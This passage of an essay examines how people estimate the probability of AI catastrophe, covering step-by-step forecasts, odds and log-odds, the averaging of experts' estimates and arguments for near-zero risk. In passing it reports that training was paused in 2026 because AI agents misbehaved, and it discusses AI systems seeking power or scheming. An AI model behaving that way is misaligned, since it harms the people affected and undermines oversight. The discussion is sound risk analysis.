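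An estimator also has to be able to imagine the conditions. The tenth step in a chain may assume a world so unlike the present one that she falls back on what she knows about today. A short list with a shared cause as its first step, as Carlsmith recommends, reduces this problem. It also avoids making her choose between 99% and 99.6%, a distinction few people can judge.

Each step must also be necessary, or nearly so. This requirement fails when more of one thing can make up for less of another. A student who needs an average of 50% over five exams doesn't have to score 50% in every one, so multiplying her chances of scoring 50% in each would badly underestimate her chance of reaching that average. Conditional probabilities would not fix this, because they would only give a more accurate estimate of her chance of scoring at least 50% in all five.

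These aims can conflict. Smaller steps often have better evidence, but there are more of them, and the later ones depend on stranger conditions.

### A test: transformative AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. It breaks the estimate into ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. The higher figures in the last column are invented.

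| Step | Their estimate | Product so far | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% | 70% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% | 50% |
| Cheap, good robots become widely available | 60% | 2.3% | 80% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% | 70% |
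| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% | 80% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% | 85% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% | 97% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | | **9.3%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that reaching 10% would take probabilities that seem unreasonably high. The last column gets close to 10% with no probability above 97%, and none above 80% in the five technical steps. A reader who is somewhat more hopeful about every step gets a total 23 times theirs.

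They expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy, and admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer. They said they had kept the steps general enough to cover many kinds of AI and had adjusted each estimate for the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world close to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's. Sanders added in the discussion that the final probability was low because they were uncertain about each step. But ten uncertain guesses justify confidence in the final probability only if every step is necessary and each guess fully accounts for the ones before it.

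Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, criticized the division into steps itself. He argued that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of computing power, and vice versa, so it is unclear what it means to have "the algorithms" without saying how much computing power is available. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each one to be above average, which gives 1/32 instead of the correct answer, one half. He later withdrew part of his criticism because the cost estimate did allow for AI much more efficient than the brain, but he still could not tell what the earlier percentages were probabilities of.

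His objection seems right about the first five steps. Smarter AI could manage with cheaper robots or fewer chips, so failing one step does not necessarily mean failing overall. But the objection does not show how much higher the total should be.

Other readers thought some of the conditional estimates looked too much like forecasts for the present world. A war over Taiwan could stop AI progress today because so many advanced chips are made there, but the fifth step assumes that chip production has grown massively, perhaps in other countries too. Sanders agreed that their figure for war might be based too closely on today's conditions.

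Another reader pointed out that the last five steps include only events that delay AI. He added three that could speed it up: an international race, a scientific breakthrough made by expensive AGI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of putting a late project back on schedule, the total would rise to about 14%. Sanders said including them was reasonable. However, this calculation could err in the other direction, because nearly all of the 14% comes from three round numbers that the reader made up. At 1% each, the total would be about 3%.

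The risk of catastrophe by 2043 could also exceed the forecast, because AI could be dangerous while still expensive and could pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. Dropping the steps about running costs and robots raises the forecast to about 4%, and also dropping the step about chips and power raises it to 9%. Sanders said he considered AGI by 2043 much more likely than the cheap, universal kind, which he and Allyn-Feuer put at 41% by 2100.

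### What has happened since 2023

Most of the new evidence concerns the first two steps, about algorithms and learning. The improvements in AI agents and the mathematical results that made Robins expect AGI sooner also make the 60% estimate for algorithms look low. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, reports that many experts doubted short timelines in 2025. In early 2026, many began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. These predictions bear on what Sanders named as his biggest disagreement with Christiano, the speed of self-improvement. But expert opinion that changes this much in a year is weaker evidence than the AI systems themselves.

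The second step still depends partly on tasks that AI must learn in the physical world. As a test, Sanders said he would become much more optimistic about AGI if self-driving cars could learn by 2030 to drive in new places with unfamiliar rules, and less optimistic if they still struggled with crowded car parks.

The 16% for running costs depends on a guess about how much computation the brain does. Sanders said a guess ten to a hundred times lower would add 10 to 20 percentage points to this step. Even the larger increase would raise the total only to 0.9%, so a big mistake about the brain would not settle whether the forecast is right.

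The training pauses of 2026 bear on the sixth and seventh steps, regulation and delays caused by AI. OpenAI paused because its agents misbehaved, not because a superintelligent system warned people to slow down, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had imagined. These pauses have so far lasted weeks, which is much too short to push AGI past 2043 unless it would otherwise have arrived just before the cutoff. A federal law that let regulators block new models would matter more. The steps about war, pandemics and depressions will remain unresolved until 2043.

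In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Bio Anchors, another detailed forecast, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation AGI would need and when that computation would become affordable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the forecast's disputed assumptions have held up, but its central date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. Bio Anchors did not multiply the probabilities of a list of yes-or-no steps, so it isn't an example of Yudkowsky's fallacy. But it shows that a forecast can be wrong even when critics challenged its assumptions one at a time and didn't find the mistakes.

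### Checks an estimator can run

An estimator can write down a probability for the whole outcome before looking at any steps, then compare it with the product of the steps' probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their result is much lower than their intuition would have suggested. They trusted the product, perhaps rightly, but a large gap is as much a reason to doubt the breakdown into steps as to doubt the intuition.

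The estimator can then group the steps differently and estimate each group directly. The last five steps together imply a 62% chance that something derails a world otherwise on course for transformative AGI. One reader wanted a single figure for all such delays, because wars and depressions can cause one another. If she puts that chance at 40% instead, the total rises only from 0.4% to 0.6%. The first three steps together imply a 3.8% chance of software that can learn nearly any job quickly and run cheaply. If she puts that chance at 20%, the total rises to 2.1%. By regrouping, she learns whether her figures agree and which part of the argument deserves more work.

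Estimating the chance that the outcome does not happen is especially useful for survival stories. The person who always answers 50% gives catastrophe a 6.25% chance when she considers the four stories, and survival a 12.5% chance when she considers Soares's three requirements. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to about 19%. She can't fix this by scaling both figures up, because she has no more reason to trust one list than the other. She has to decide whether Soares's requirements are really necessary and whether the four stories are really independent sources of hope.

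If a forecaster's answers still disagree after she has looked for missing routes to catastrophe and weak conditional estimates, she can give the range instead of choosing one. Suppose one reasonable way of dividing the question gives 2% and another gives 15%. She may think 8% is her best single estimate, but she cannot offer it as a lower bound unless she can explain what is wrong with the division that gave 2%.

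## What do odds and log-odds show about small probabilities?

It takes about as much evidence to move from the strong optimist's 0.01% to 1% as it does to move from 1% to 50%. This is hard to see on a scale from 0 to 100%, where 0.01% and 1% are almost indistinguishable and both are far from 50%. It is easier to see when the probabilities are written as odds.

### From probabilities to bits

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

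O = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 6.25% gives odds of 0.0625/0.9375, or 1 to 15. The formula p = O/(1 + O) converts odds O back to a probability. Pollock (2011) thinks odds suit rough judgements better than percentages, because someone who says "95%" has to explain why she didn't say 94% or 96%, while "5 to 1" sounds tentative.

Odds also make it easier to update on evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E, and it gives the probability of "not H" in the same way:

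P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

P(not H|E) = P(not H) × P(E|not H) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), which is often the hardest part to estimate:

new odds = old odds × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

The last fraction is the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky's *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* gives the example of a die and a bell. The bell rings 20% of the time when the die shows a one, and 10% of the time otherwise. Before anyone hears the bell, the odds of a one are 1 to 5. The Bayes factor for a ring is 2, so the new odds are 2 to 5, a probability of 2/7, or about 29%.

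Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, and evidence that doubles the odds adds one bit. Yudkowsky uses decibels, each about a third of a bit.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −13.3 bits |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 bits |
| 6.25% | 1 to 15 | −3.9 bits |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 bits |

Suppose a jar holds 9,999 fair coins and one with heads on both sides. A woman draws a coin at random and flips it repeatedly. The probability that she has the two-headed coin starts at 0.01%. Each time the coin lands heads, the odds that it is two-headed double, because a two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads. After seven heads in a row the probability is 1.3%, and after fourteen it is 62%. The first seven flips and the second seven are equally strong evidence, but the first seven raise the probability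 by about one percentage point and the second seven by about 61.

Someone who starts at even odds and ends at 0.01% therefore needs twice as much evidence against catastrophe as someone who also starts at even odds but ends at 1%. A very low probability can also be a starting point. The woman with the coin was at 0.01% before she had any evidence because she knew what was in the jar, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI.

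Bits add up only if each piece of evidence is new. If two newspapers report the same incident, the second report adds almost no evidence. Each Bayes factor has to be conditional on the evidence already counted, just as each survival story's probability has to be conditional on the earlier stories having failed.

### Why zero is infinitely far away

Each bit of evidence against a claim roughly halves a small probability, and no finite number of halvings reaches zero. Probabilities of 0 and 1 correspond to log-odds of minus and plus infinity, so Yudkowsky concludes that certainty would require infinitely strong evidence. He also points out that the ordinary probability scale hides large differences in evidence near 0 and 1. The step from 0.9999 to 0.99999 looks smaller than the step from 0.502 to 0.503, but it takes more than 500 times as much evidence.

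Yudkowsky also proposes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities. He is not certain even that a die will show a number from one to six, because it might land on its edge. Many of his readers objected that probability theory needs both values. "It will rain tomorrow or it won't" has a probability of 1, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes have to add up to 1. He accepts that mathematicians would have to derive some standard theorems again without this assumption. The objection seems right about logic, but it does not justify certainty about the future of AI, which is not a matter of logic.

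If Marc Andreessen's P(doom) of 0% is meant literally, nothing AI systems do could raise it, because odds of zero multiplied by any Bayes factor are still zero. He may just be rounding down, in which case 0% could mean one in a thousand or one in a trillion, which are about 30 bits apart in log-odds. Ruling out zero therefore does not give a useful lower bound.

### Bayes factors in arguments about AI

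Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, started from a probability of 30.63%, which he got from the first version of his list of claims. He then applied Bayes factors of 0.75 for the failed predictions of doom, 0.2 for the superforecasters and 0.6 for the calm of developers and officials. Their product is 0.09, or about 3.5 bits of evidence against catastrophe.

He mistakenly multiplied the probability by 0.09, when Bayes' rule requires multiplying the odds. His baseline odds were 0.3063/0.6937, or about 0.44. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 gives odds of about 0.04 and a probability of 3.8%, instead of his 2.76%.

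The error is modest here because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small, but it would be much larger with a high baseline. One reader noticed that Robins's factors could only produce an answer between 0% and 9%, whatever probability he got from his list of claims. The correct method has no such ceiling. If the list had given 99%, the same factors would have reduced it only to 90%. His published figure therefore resulted partly from an upper limit he had imposed by accident.

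The sizes of the factors are also open to question. A factor of 0.2 means superforecasters would be five times as likely to give low figures if AI were safe as if it were going to cause a catastrophe. Another reader pointed out that the study Robins relied on had deliberately sought forecasters who were sceptical about AI. People chosen for their scepticism would probably give low figures in either case, so their answers would be weak evidence, with a factor close to 1.

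The three factors also overlap. Superforecasters know that past predictions of doom were wrong, and they can see whether developers look worried. If they already took both into account, only the factor of 0.2 should apply, and Robins's estimate would be 8.1%.

He reached a similar figure another way in his debate with Shapira, where he revised the factors and his estimate rose from about 3% to 8%. They discussed why this change is bigger than it looks. It multiplies the odds by 2.8, or about 1.5 bits, and an equally strong update would move someone from 50% to 74%.

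Zoellner uses bits more directly in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. Zoellner ignores long lists of reasons for doom, because anyone can write an equally long list of reasons for hope. The remaining arguments are mostly that AI will be powerful and that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. Zoellner treats them as one weak argument worth a single bit, and says this would raise the 13% on a prediction market to 30%. The correct figure is 23%. Doubling the odds of 13 to 87 gives odds of 0.30, so Zoellner may have forgotten to convert the odds back into a probability.

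A reader who starts near 50% because they think AI has no useful precedent would reach 67% after accepting the same bit. The strong optimist would move from 0.01% to 0.02%. All three agree on how strong the argument is, so Zoellner's request for better arguments addresses only part of the disagreement. Likewise, showing that there are at least three bits of evidence for catastrophe does not set a minimum probability unless there is also a limit on how low a person can reasonably start.

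### Measuring progress by the odds of survival

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment, and that people should aim to help it "die with dignity". He measured dignity in humanity's log-odds of survival. A project that raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% would add about one bit of dignity, even though the probability would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

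The proposal assumes an S-shaped relationship between effort and success. Suppose alignment research must reach some unknown standard for humanity to survive. A little more research hardly changes the chance of survival when the total is far below or far above the likely standard, but changes it a lot when the total is close to it. If the uncertainty about the standard follows a logistic curve, each extra unit of research adds the same number of bits to the log-odds of survival everywhere on the curve.

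Some readers liked log-odds because people with very different estimates can use them to discuss the same piece of work. After a major research breakthrough, an optimist might lower her estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist might lower his from 99% to 98%. Her estimate has halved, while his has fallen by only about 1%. In log-odds, however, the changes are nearly equal, at 1.2 bits for her and 1.0 for him. One reader compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark, where learning one digit is worth 3.3 bits whether the lock has three dials or ten.

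Others doubted that the logarithms added anything. One had never seen anyone use them in an alignment calculation rigorous enough to be useful. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the goal of maximising the log-odds of survival for the sake of argument, but calls the language of dignity depressing and likely to make people less effective.

A more serious objection is that comparing projects by bits can lead to choosing the wrong one. Suppose the situation is equally likely to be nearly hopeless, with a 0.1% chance of survival, or undecided, with a 50% chance. One project would double the odds of survival, but only in the hopeless case, and another would multiply them by 1.4, but only in the undecided case. The first adds a full bit where it works, and the second adds about half a bit. But where they work, the first raises the chance of survival by about a tenth of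 a percentage point and the second by about eight points, so the second is the better choice for anyone who wants humanity to survive.

### Evidence adds in bits, but harm does not

The two projects illustrate a general limit of log-odds. Bits measure how much evidence a person needs to change her mind, while expected harm is proportional to the probability itself. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a risk of 0.01% corresponds to 800,000 expected deaths, 1% to 80 million and 50% to four billion. Moving from 1% to 50% therefore adds almost fifty times as many expected deaths as moving from 0.01% to 1%, although both take about the same amount of evidence.

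When people think about how their own opinions may change, the expected increases and decreases also have to balance in probability, not in bits. Carlsmith observes that many people became much more worried about AI when they tried new models such as GPT-4. This is reasonable if the models surprised them. But someone with a low estimate should not be able to predict that she will raise it, because if she could, she would have a reason to raise it now.

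More precisely, her present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, each weighted by how likely she is to end up holding it. This gives a lower bound. Suppose she puts the risk at 1% today but admits a 10% chance that new evidence will persuade her within a few years that it is 50%. Her estimate today should then be at least 0.1 × 50%, or 5%. To keep her 1%, she has to believe the chance of being persuaded is no more than 2%.

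The bound applies only if she expects to change her mind for good reasons. If she predicts that a frightening film or social pressure will make her more worried, she doesn't have to adjust her estimate in advance. The bound is still a useful test for anyone whose estimate is near zero, because many people find it easier to imagine the evidence that would change their minds than to estimate the probability of catastrophe directly.

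### Combining different people's estimates

Three people put the risk at 0.01%, 1% and 50%. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of their figures is 17%. Averaging their log-odds, which are −13.3, −6.6 and 0 bits, gives −6.6 bits, or about 1%. This second method is called the geometric mean of odds, because averaging the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root.

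Jaime Sevilla, who studies forecasting, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining forecasts. He cites two large comparisons in which it did better than the arithmetic mean and the median. It also gives the same result whether people combine their estimates before or after updating on shared evidence. Suppose all three people learn something with a Bayes factor of 4. Each person's log-odds rise by two bits, so the average rises by two bits too. With the arithmetic mean, updating the combined 17% gives 45%, but updating each person's estimate and then averaging gives 28%.

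A defender of the arithmetic mean can reasonably reply that the new evidence was less surprising to the person who said 50%, so the group should now trust her more. If the group gives her estimate more weight to reflect this, it gets 45% whether it averages before or after updating on the evidence.

The geometric mean also gives a lot of influence to anyone who writes an extreme number. If the lowest of the three estimates were one in a billion instead of one in ten thousand, the arithmetic mean would stay at 17%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1% to 0.02%. A single answer of 0% would make it zero. This influence is reasonable if the extra zeros reflect real knowledge, but people who have never practised estimating very small probabilities may write them casually.

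The right way to average estimates depends on why they differ. If several people have each seen part of the evidence, averaging log-odds makes sense, though the result can be too moderate because their separate pieces of evidence should add up. If they hold mutually exclusive theories, the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is better, as Sevilla agrees. The pessimist and the strong optimist from the four-story table seem to hold theories of this kind. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 32.8%, while averaging their log-odds gives only 1.4%.

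Robins's later figure of 17.42% also depends on this choice, because it is a weighted arithmetic mean of his own estimate and the superforecasters'. He mentions that he could have combined the figures logarithmically. With the same weights, that would have given about 4.9%. He knew of no established rule for adjusting his estimate toward those of people he only partly trusts. The choice of method affects this result more than any of his changes to the list of claims.

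The arithmetic mean also preserves the kind of lower bound that the hard world gave. If a pessimistic theory has some chance of being right, it keeps the average above a fixed minimum, however low the other theories' probabilities are. The geometric mean of odds has no such minimum and can fall toward zero as those probabilities do.

### "Dissolving AI Risk"

"Dissolving AI Risk", an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, argues that estimates of AI risk are too high because they ignore uncertainty about each step. Froolow surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum about a version of Carlsmith's argument. The survey set no deadline, assumed that people build AGI, and excluded catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse it.

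Froolow combined the answers to each question and multiplied the results, which gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow then ran a simulation that picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the six answers to get the risk in one possible world. It repeated this 5,000 times. The risk was below 1% in 33.2% of these worlds, below 3% in more than half, and above 35% in 7.6%. The headline estimate, the geometric mean of the odds across all the worlds, was 1.6%.

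Low answers affect a product more than high answers do. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of the six is 10% instead, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%. When opinions vary widely, most random combinations include at least one low answer, so most of the simulated worlds look fairly safe.

Froolow borrowed the method from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have found no signs of alien life. Suppose a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average number would be five billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising, because it had a 50% chance. The average is misleading here because the question is whether any aliens exist.

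Several readers objected that the comparison fails for AI, because the quantity in each simulated world is already a probability. One of them gave an example with two coins. The first is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. A player wins if both land heads, so her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. Over many games, with a new second coin each time, she would win about 25%, which is the arithmetic mean of the two chances. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If a bet paid her $80 for a win and cost her $20 for a loss, she would refuse it if she relied on the 9% figure, although accepting would gain her $5 a game on average.

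Froolow's results show the same problem. If 7.6% of possible worlds have a risk above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the mean risk. This lower bound is already higher than the headline estimate of 1.6%. The simulation's arithmetic mean was 9.65%.

Froolow replied that the data came from a survey of opinions, for which the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable default, but preferred it only weakly. The essay's main point was that any single average hides the difference between safe and dangerous worlds. Froolow compared the situation to buying a house with a 10% risk of fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by one bad electrician have a 50% risk and all the others have a 1% risk. The buyer should find out who did the wiring, because a 50% risk calls for a very different response than a 1% risk.

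This is good advice when she can find out. If she has to buy insurance first, 10% is still the right figure, and an insurer that used the geometric mean of the odds, about 2.3%, would soon go bankrupt. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on Astral Codex Ten, similarly points out that a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next flip, so someone who states that probability doesn't have to add a second one for how reliable it is. The difference between the coins matters only for what she would learn from further flips.

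Treating the 5,000 results as possible worlds is also a problem. A respondent might write 50% because she thinks alignment will succeed or fail by chance, or because she thinks it is either very easy or nearly impossible and doesn't know which. The survey records the same answer in both cases, so it can't show how many safe worlds there are. The 33.2% is the share of random combinations of answers that multiply to less than 1%.

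Picking each answer from a different person also ignores how one person's answers are related. When Froolow multiplied each person's own six answers instead, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.65% to about 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to 2.3%. Froolow considered this difference too small to undermine the approach. But treating the steps as unrelated had cut the arithmetic mean by almost half, before using the geometric mean of the odds lowered the estimate further.

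Log-odds cannot represent 0% or 100%, so Froolow changed these answers to 1% and 99%. As a result, an answer of 0.1% was treated as lower than an answer of 0%. Changing the zeros to one in a million would have been just as defensible, and it would have lowered the geometric mean further while barely changing the arithmetic mean.

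## Can a probability close to zero be justified?

Some probabilities really are tiny. A lottery ticket may have a one-in-ten-million chance of winning the jackpot, and the operator can be confident of this because she knows how the draw works. A scientific estimate of the risk of a disaster usually depends on a longer argument, which may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues therefore write the probability as:

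P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The case where the argument is sound adds about 1 in a million to her estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds 10 in a million. Her total is about 11 in a million, most of it from the possibility that the report is wrong.

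The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Journals retract only about six papers in 100,000, but Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that they would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

They distinguish three kinds of flaw. The calculation can contain an error, as when engineers confused imperial and metric units and lost a Mars probe in 1999. The model can leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. The background theory can also be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

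Estimates of AI risk contain slips too, as Robins's and Zoellner's did. But a wrong model or theory is a bigger worry, because nobody has a tested theory of how AI systems much more capable than people would behave. The same doubt should also lower very high estimates. If someone is 99.9% sure of catastrophe, almost any flaw in her argument should make her less sure.

### A flawed argument about a safe machine

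Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. They reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the visible stars. Their argument took about thirty steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

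The argument had a gap, and the collider ran for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed it. The argument relied on the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider still appeared to be safe.

Ord and colleagues asked how safe the Large Hadron Collider would be if its safety report were wrong. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the risk had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the report had only a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given such a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They said nobody really knew this chance, and that it would be too bold to assume such a low figure without further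 argument. The numbers were only illustrations, but Ord and colleagues concluded that the report should not settle the question of safety.

### Does the same doubt set a minimum for AI?

Neither term in the formula can be negative, so the second term alone gives a lower bound:

P(X) ≥ P(X|not A) × P(not A)

This bound is useful only if the risk given a flawed argument is not tiny. If a student makes an algebra mistake while trying to prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, her proof is certainly flawed, but dropping the pencil is still harmless.

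If applied carelessly, the formula would give every imaginable disaster a substantial minimum probability. If that minimum were 11 in a million, 100,000 mutually exclusive disasters would have a total probability of at least 110%, which is impossible. Ord and colleagues answer the pencil objection by saying that the world seems just as likely to end because someone didn't drop the pencil, so the two risks cancel out. That explains why people can ignore the risk when deciding whether to drop a pencil, but not what probability they should assign to it.

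With AI, the important question is how much risk would remain if the argument for safety failed. The table shows the highest risk a sceptic can accept in that case and still keep her total estimate at or below a given figure.

| Chance that her argument is flawed | For a total of 0.01% | For a total of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

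Few arguments about a technology that doesn't exist yet deserve 99% confidence. Someone who is 99% confident in her argument that AI is safe, and who puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a million, must believe the risk would still be at most one in 10,000 if the argument were wrong. She may have other reasons to believe this, but she needs to defend them too. AI also differs from the pencil because people have described ways it could cause a catastrophe. Many experts who find these plausible put the risk at several percent or more. Their figures may be too high, but they make it hard to defend one in 10,000 as the risk that remains if the argument fails.

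### LeCun's case for a very low figure

LeCun has put the risk below 0.01% and described it as less likely than an asteroid wiping humanity out. The second claim is much stronger. Ord and colleagues cite an annual probability of about one in a billion for a large asteroid impact, or one in ten million per century, which is a thousand times lower than 0.01%. More recently, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), LeCun said any guess would be a wild one but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is compatible with a much higher probability than the asteroid comparison is.

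LeCun's main argument comes from the history of engineering. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him comparing worries about aligning superhuman AI today to worries about turbojet safety in 1920. Engineers made aircraft and cars safe by gradually refining them, and he expects the same with AI. He says mistakes may hurt some people along the way but will not wipe out humanity. He also thinks that until there is a halfway credible design for superhuman AI, debating its dangers is like debating the sex of angels.

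LeCun told the BBC that the fear of AI wanting to take over is "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he calls fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and says they are harming teenagers' mental health. That is a reason to discuss the risk carefully, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

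The turbojet comparison supports a low probability better than a tiny one. Someone in 1920 who didn't know how jet engines would be designed wouldn't have known how they would fail either. As Yampolskiy objects, gradual refinement also works only if people survive the failures. If LeCun were 95% confident that gradual refinement would work, and the risk were 2% if it didn't, his total would be at least 0.1%, ten times the figure he gave.

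*Munk AI debate* traces much of the disagreement to a technical question. LeCun believes he knows in broad outline how to build human-level AI that remains subservient to people. The essay predicts that his approach would produce systems that pursue their own interests without caring about humanity. LeCun may be right, but nobody has built such a system, so his design can't yet justify a risk estimate of one in 10,000.

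He may not need that much confidence. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* interprets his view as a practical judgment that the problem looks manageable in several ways, so people should press ahead and reconsider if things start to look bad. Someone with a P(doom) of 1% could accept this plan if she expected to see trouble coming. But she would have to rule out a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, which could leave no time to reconsider. LeCun has called such a jump "utterly impossible". The response agrees that an extremely sudden jump is very unlikely, but considers "utterly impossible" too strong.

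### Do specific stories deserve tiny probabilities?

Thorstad's estimate is much lower than LeCun's. As a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, he put the probability of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. He thinks the leading arguments for expecting such power-seeking fail. Without a good argument for it, the catastrophe is one specific story about the future, and most specific stories are very unlikely. For example, a story with twenty independent details, each with a 50% chance of being true, has a probability of about one in a million.

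Carlsmith's six premises show how much confidence Thorstad's figure requires. The first two concern whether people can build the systems and have strong incentives to do so. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 65% and 80% for these must give the other four an average of about 2.5% each to reach Thorstad's figure. Anyone who finds the arguments about power-seeking weak might give one or two premises a probability that low, but it is harder to justify for all four, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The fifth, for example, assumes that AI systems have already sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. It is hard to see why the chance that they go on to disempower humanity would then be only 2.5%.

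From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* defends very low probabilities more generally. It criticizes people who distrust every particular story about AI catastrophe but still treat 1% or 5% as a minimum, arguing that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. For example, the chance that twenty fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for forty it is less than one in a trillion. The paper also points out that past scientific and industrial revolutions all ran into diminishing returns long before anything like superintelligence.

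The coins are a good example of a justified tiny probability, but even a small chance of model error can make the estimate far too low. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody has replaced all forty coins with two-headed ones, forty heads becomes about a thousand times as likely. And if probabilities in large systems approach either 0 or 1, nobody can tell from the size of the system which to expect for AI.

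The author rejects this appeal to model error. He says that a well-supported pattern should stand until someone finds contrary evidence or a definite flaw, and that worrying about unidentified errors belongs in debates about religion, such as the one over Pascal's wager. But the cosmic-ray argument had a gap even when people could point to no definite flaw in it. Unidentified flaws matter more in subjects that people understand less well, so they hardly matter for coins but could matter a great deal for AI.

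Another problem is that "AI catastrophe" covers many scenarios. If 10,000 mutually exclusive scenarios each have a probability of one in 100,000, their total probability is 10%. One reader of the essay reaches a low but substantial P(doom) in roughly this way, by adding up the chances of a badly trained agent, a deliberately destructive system and a system that schemes. That reader also rightly asks whether each scenario is supported by real evidence or was given a small probability only because nobody wanted to set it to zero.

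The record of past technology supports only a moderately low probability. Suppose people have made a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none has killed everyone. If each had carried a 3% risk of doing so, humanity would have had about a 5% chance of surviving all hundred. So the record is evidence against a risk much above 3% for a typical invention, but it can't distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. AI may also not be a typical invention. Another reader of the essay compares it to the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, after which every other human species disappeared.

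### Hanania's eight objections

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the essayist Hanania combines many uncertain objections to the case for doom. He thinks the case fails if even one of them is right, so ten independent objections, each with a 20% chance of being right, would reduce the probability of doom to about 11%. He then lists eight objections, with probabilities that he says he made up.

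| Objection | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| Greater intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns | 25% |
| Alignment turns out to be easy | 30% |
| AI seeks power only if people program it to | 25% |
| Intelligent AI is naturally benevolent | 10% |
| AI finds it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% |
| AI systems keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
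| People misunderstand what intelligence is | 35% |

The chance that all eight of Hanania's objections are wrong is about 12% if they are independent. He acknowledges that some overlap. The third could be part of the second, and the first and last are similar. Merging each pair and keeping the higher of its two probabilities raises the chance that all are wrong to about 22%. He expects objections he hasn't thought of to lower this chance, but bringing even 12% down to 0.01% would take 32 more objections, each independent and with a 20% chance of being right.

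A reader objected that the method works equally well in reverse, because AI could kill everyone in many ways and the chance of avoiding them all must be tiny. Either list is weak evidence unless its items are separate and each probability has some support.

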